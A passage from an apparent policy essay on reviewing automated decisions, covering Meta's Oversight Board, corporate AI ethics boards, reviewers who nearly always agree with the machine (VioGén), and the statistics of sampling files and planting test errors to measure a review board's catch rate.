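The Board has also asked Meta to make its automated moderation fairer and easier to contest. In a 2024 paper on moderation by AI, it examined the design of Meta's automated systems and urged platforms to consider human rights around the world when they use such tools. On the Board's recommendation, Meta now lets users add context when they appeal against the removal of a post for hate speech. This could help especially with satire, because an automated system may recognise a slur but miss the joke. The added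 context also gives later reviewers evidence that was not available for the first decision, much as the employer's letter did in the housing case.

For its first five years, the Board reviewed decisions about content but not Meta's approach to disabling accounts. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) announced the Board's first review of a disabled account, an Instagram account with 70,000 followers that had been used to threaten a journalist. According to Punto Informatico's *L'Oversight Board di Meta critica i ban e chiede più trasparenza*, the Board upheld the ban but found the process opaque and inconsistent.

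The Board received more than 750 public comments on the case. People complained of bans without an explanation or a chance to appeal, and of automated decisions made without human involvement. The Board advised Meta to tell users when it had used AI to penalise their account and to let them explain themselves in writing. The comments came from people with a grievance, so they can't show how often Meta bans accounts wrongly. But they point to a type of decision that the Board would have kept missing if it had continued to review only posts, however well its panels judged them.

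The Board can also comment without waiting for a case. In October 2026 its co-chairs issued *Oversight Board Statement On Protecting Election Integrity On Meta Platforms* (Oversight Board, 2026), about Meta's handling of the "No Kings" Instagram account and of elections in Brazil and elsewhere. Such statements can put public pressure on Meta, but only the Board's case decisions are binding.

### Company ethics boards

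Ethics boards at AI companies usually advise directors or managers on broader matters than individual decisions, such as which systems to release and which partners to accept. Existing boards have had 5 to 22 members. Such a board can keep up with its work more easily than the Oversight Board, because a company releases only a few major systems a year. The more common weakness is that the company can ignore or dissolve the board.

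Google announced an external advisory council and closed it one week later, after protests over two of its members. Axon, a maker of police equipment, had an ethics board that held two official meetings a year. In 2022 the company announced plans to put taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine of its eleven members resigned. The resignations attracted attention, but they removed most of the people who might have objected to the next plan.

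Microsoft and Google DeepMind have used internal committees instead. DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, for example, advises the company on whether to develop or release a model. Employees usually know more than outsiders about how a system works and what their colleagues worry about, but managers can fire them. An external board has more freedom to object, but it depends on the company for much of its information.

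A contract can oblige a company to follow an external board, as Meta's does, but if the company refuses, a court will usually award compensation rather than force it to comply. Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust a stronger position by issuing it a special class of shares, which let the trust elect some of the company's directors, and eventually a majority. Company law generally protects this right, which gives the trust power over who runs the company but not over any particular release.

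In 2020 the British exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

The voting rule can also make a board ineffective, depending on what happens if the vote fails. Suppose eleven members consider a dangerous release, and each independently recognises the danger 60% of the time. If a simple majority can stop the release, they stop it 75% of the time. If stopping it takes eight votes, they succeed only 30% of the time. If the release instead needs eight votes to go ahead, it passes only 3% of the time. Under a fixed threshold, each absent member also counts as a vote for whatever happens by default.

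### When reviewers nearly always agree with the machine

The power to override an automated decision has little effect if reviewers don't use it. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence, and officers can depart from its recommendation. An external audit cited by the European Data Protection Supervisor found that they followed it in 95% of cases.

Such a high rate of agreement could mean that the system is usually right or that officers rarely question it. It also limits how many errors they can catch. If the system were wrong in 10% of cases, officers who departed from it in 5% could catch at most half of its errors. If it were wrong in only 2% of cases, they could catch every error and still overrule some correct recommendations. An agency therefore needs an independent estimate of the system's error rate before it can tell whether 95% is too high.

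The EDPS advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to treat the system as if it decided alone. It suggests that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's recommendation, and that outside auditors check how often they depart from it. It also recommends Laux's six principles, including collective decisions, but warns that they may not work in an organisation whose norms are biased. For example, three reviewers who have all learned to assume that most claimants cheat would probably confirm one another's suspicion.

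### What a board can find in a sample

If three reviewers each spent half an hour on every file, an agency that makes a million decisions a year would need 1.5 million hours of review annually. The agency could instead give its board a random sample. The EDPS considers this practical for large caseloads but points out that the sampled decisions have already taken effect and that the review doesn't directly help people outside the sample.

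Suppose a particular type of error affects 1% of the agency's decisions, or 10,000 people a year. A sample of *n* decisions contains at least one instance with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 95% for a sample of 300. But the board also has to recognise the error when it sees it. If its catch rate is *c*, the probability that it recognises at least one instance is

1 − (1 − 0.01*c*)ⁿ.

With the 35.2% catch rate calculated earlier for three independent reviewers, the probability that the board recognises at least one instance in 300 files falls to about 65%. The board therefore has roughly a one in three chance of missing a problem that affects 10,000 people. It would need to read 850 files to raise the probability to 95%.

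These figures assume that the board is equally likely to catch every instance, but a given type of error may be much easier or harder to catch than average. In an earlier example, each reviewer caught 70% of easy errors and 10% of hard ones. The table gives the results for a majority vote of three reviewers.

| Type of error (each affects 1% of decisions) | Board's catch rate | Chance of recognising at least one in 300 | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
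|---|---|---|---|
| Always recognised | 100% | 95% | 299 |
| Easy | 78.4% | 91% | 381 |
| Average | 35.2% | 65% | 850 |
| Hard | 2.8% | 8% | about 10,700 |

A board that can't recognize a type of error will miss it no matter how many files it reviews. If an agency's board finds no errors in 300 files, the system may therefore be free of common errors, or the board may be unable to recognize them.

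How the board divides its reading also matters. If all three members read the same 300 files, they spend 450 hours. They could instead each read a different 300, covering 900 files in total, and pass on only those that look wrong. If each member catches 40% of errors and falsely flags 5% of correct decisions, they would pass on about 48 files. The other two members would then read each of these, and the board would overturn the decision if at least one agreed with the first reader.

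This would take about 500 hours and raise the chance of recognising at least one instance of the error from 65% to 90%. The board would wrongly overturn about four correct decisions instead of two. The second-stage readers would know that a colleague had already flagged the file, so their judgements would be less independent than assumed here. Even so, an agency with limited time will often learn more by reading many files once and voting on the doubtful ones than by reading a few files three times.

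Random samples often miss errors that affect a small group. Suppose 1% of claimants are seasonal workers and the system gets 10% of their claims wrong. These errors make up only 0.1% of all decisions, so a random sample of 300 decisions would contain at least one of them just 26% of the time. A sample of 30 seasonal workers' claims would contain at least one 96% of the time. The EDPS recommends samples that represent different groups, with closer scrutiny of cases that are high-risk or in which the system has low confidence. But the agency must first suspect that seasonal workers need a separate sample, and appeals and complaints may help it notice this.

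When the board finds an error in one file, correcting it doesn't help the other 9,999 claimants unless the agency also finds out why the system made the mistake, searches for similar cases and reopens them. A sampling board needs the power to start such a search, or at least the Oversight Board's power to require a public answer.

### Planting errors to test the board

The sampling calculation is useful only if the agency knows its board's catch rate. Airports measure a similar rate for luggage screeners. Their software, called Threat Image Projection, occasionally adds a fictional weapon or other threat to an X-ray image, and the screener learns immediately whether she has spotted it. The EDPS recommends the method mainly as a way to keep people alert when real threats are rare, but it also produces a record of hits and misses.

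An agency could plant wrong decisions among a board's ordinary files in the same way. It might take an old refusal that later evidence proved wrong, change the names and dates, and return it to the queue with the evidence a careful reviewer would need to spot the error. The share of planted errors the board catches then estimates its catch rate. The agency could also plant decisions verified as correct and measure the false-alarm rate by counting how many the board flags. It would have to remove all the test files before anyone acted on them.

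A small test measures a board's catch rate only roughly. If the board catches 18 of 50 planted errors, its measured rate is 36%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 50%. If it catches 72 of 200, the range narrows to 30% to 43%. In a system that errs 2% of the time, planting 200 errors while keeping them as rare as real ones requires 10,000 cases. A small board may need several years to get through that many, so it would do better to run the test continuously than as a single examination.

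Once the agency knows both rates, it can estimate something that reversal figures alone can't reveal, which is how often the machine is wrong. If the board overturns a share *R* of a random sample, the error rate is

*e* = (*R* − *f*)/(*c* − *f*),

where *c* is the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. For example, suppose the board overturns 141 of 10,000 decisions, or 1.41%, with a catch rate of 35.2% and a false-alarm rate of 0.725%. The formula gives an error rate of 2.0%. If the false-alarm rate were actually 1%, the estimate would fall to 1.2%. The agency therefore has to test correct decisions as carefully as wrong ones, and probably in much larger numbers.

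Planted cases can also help distinguish a shared blind spot from a problem in the discussion or vote, if each member records a private verdict first. Suppose the agency plants 100 errors and each of the three members catches 40 alone. If their errors were independent, all three would miss about 22. If all three miss 45, they probably share a blind spot, and the agency should look for a different kind of reviewer. If at least two members privately catch each of 35 errors but the board overturns only 20 of the erroneous decisions, the discussion or final vote is losing correct judgements.

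The method works less well when there is no agreed answer. An agency can prove that an employer entered the wrong date, but reasonable people may disagree about whether a joke is hateful, and the Oversight Board often takes up questions like that. For such cases the agency could compare the board's verdicts with a second board's, which would show how often the two boards agree but not whether either was right.

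Even among factual errors, an agency can plant only the types it already knows about. Its staff may overlook the same errors as the board, and would then design a test that the board passes too easily. Some test cases should therefore come from outside the agency, for example from court rulings, successful complaints or payroll records that employers have corrected.
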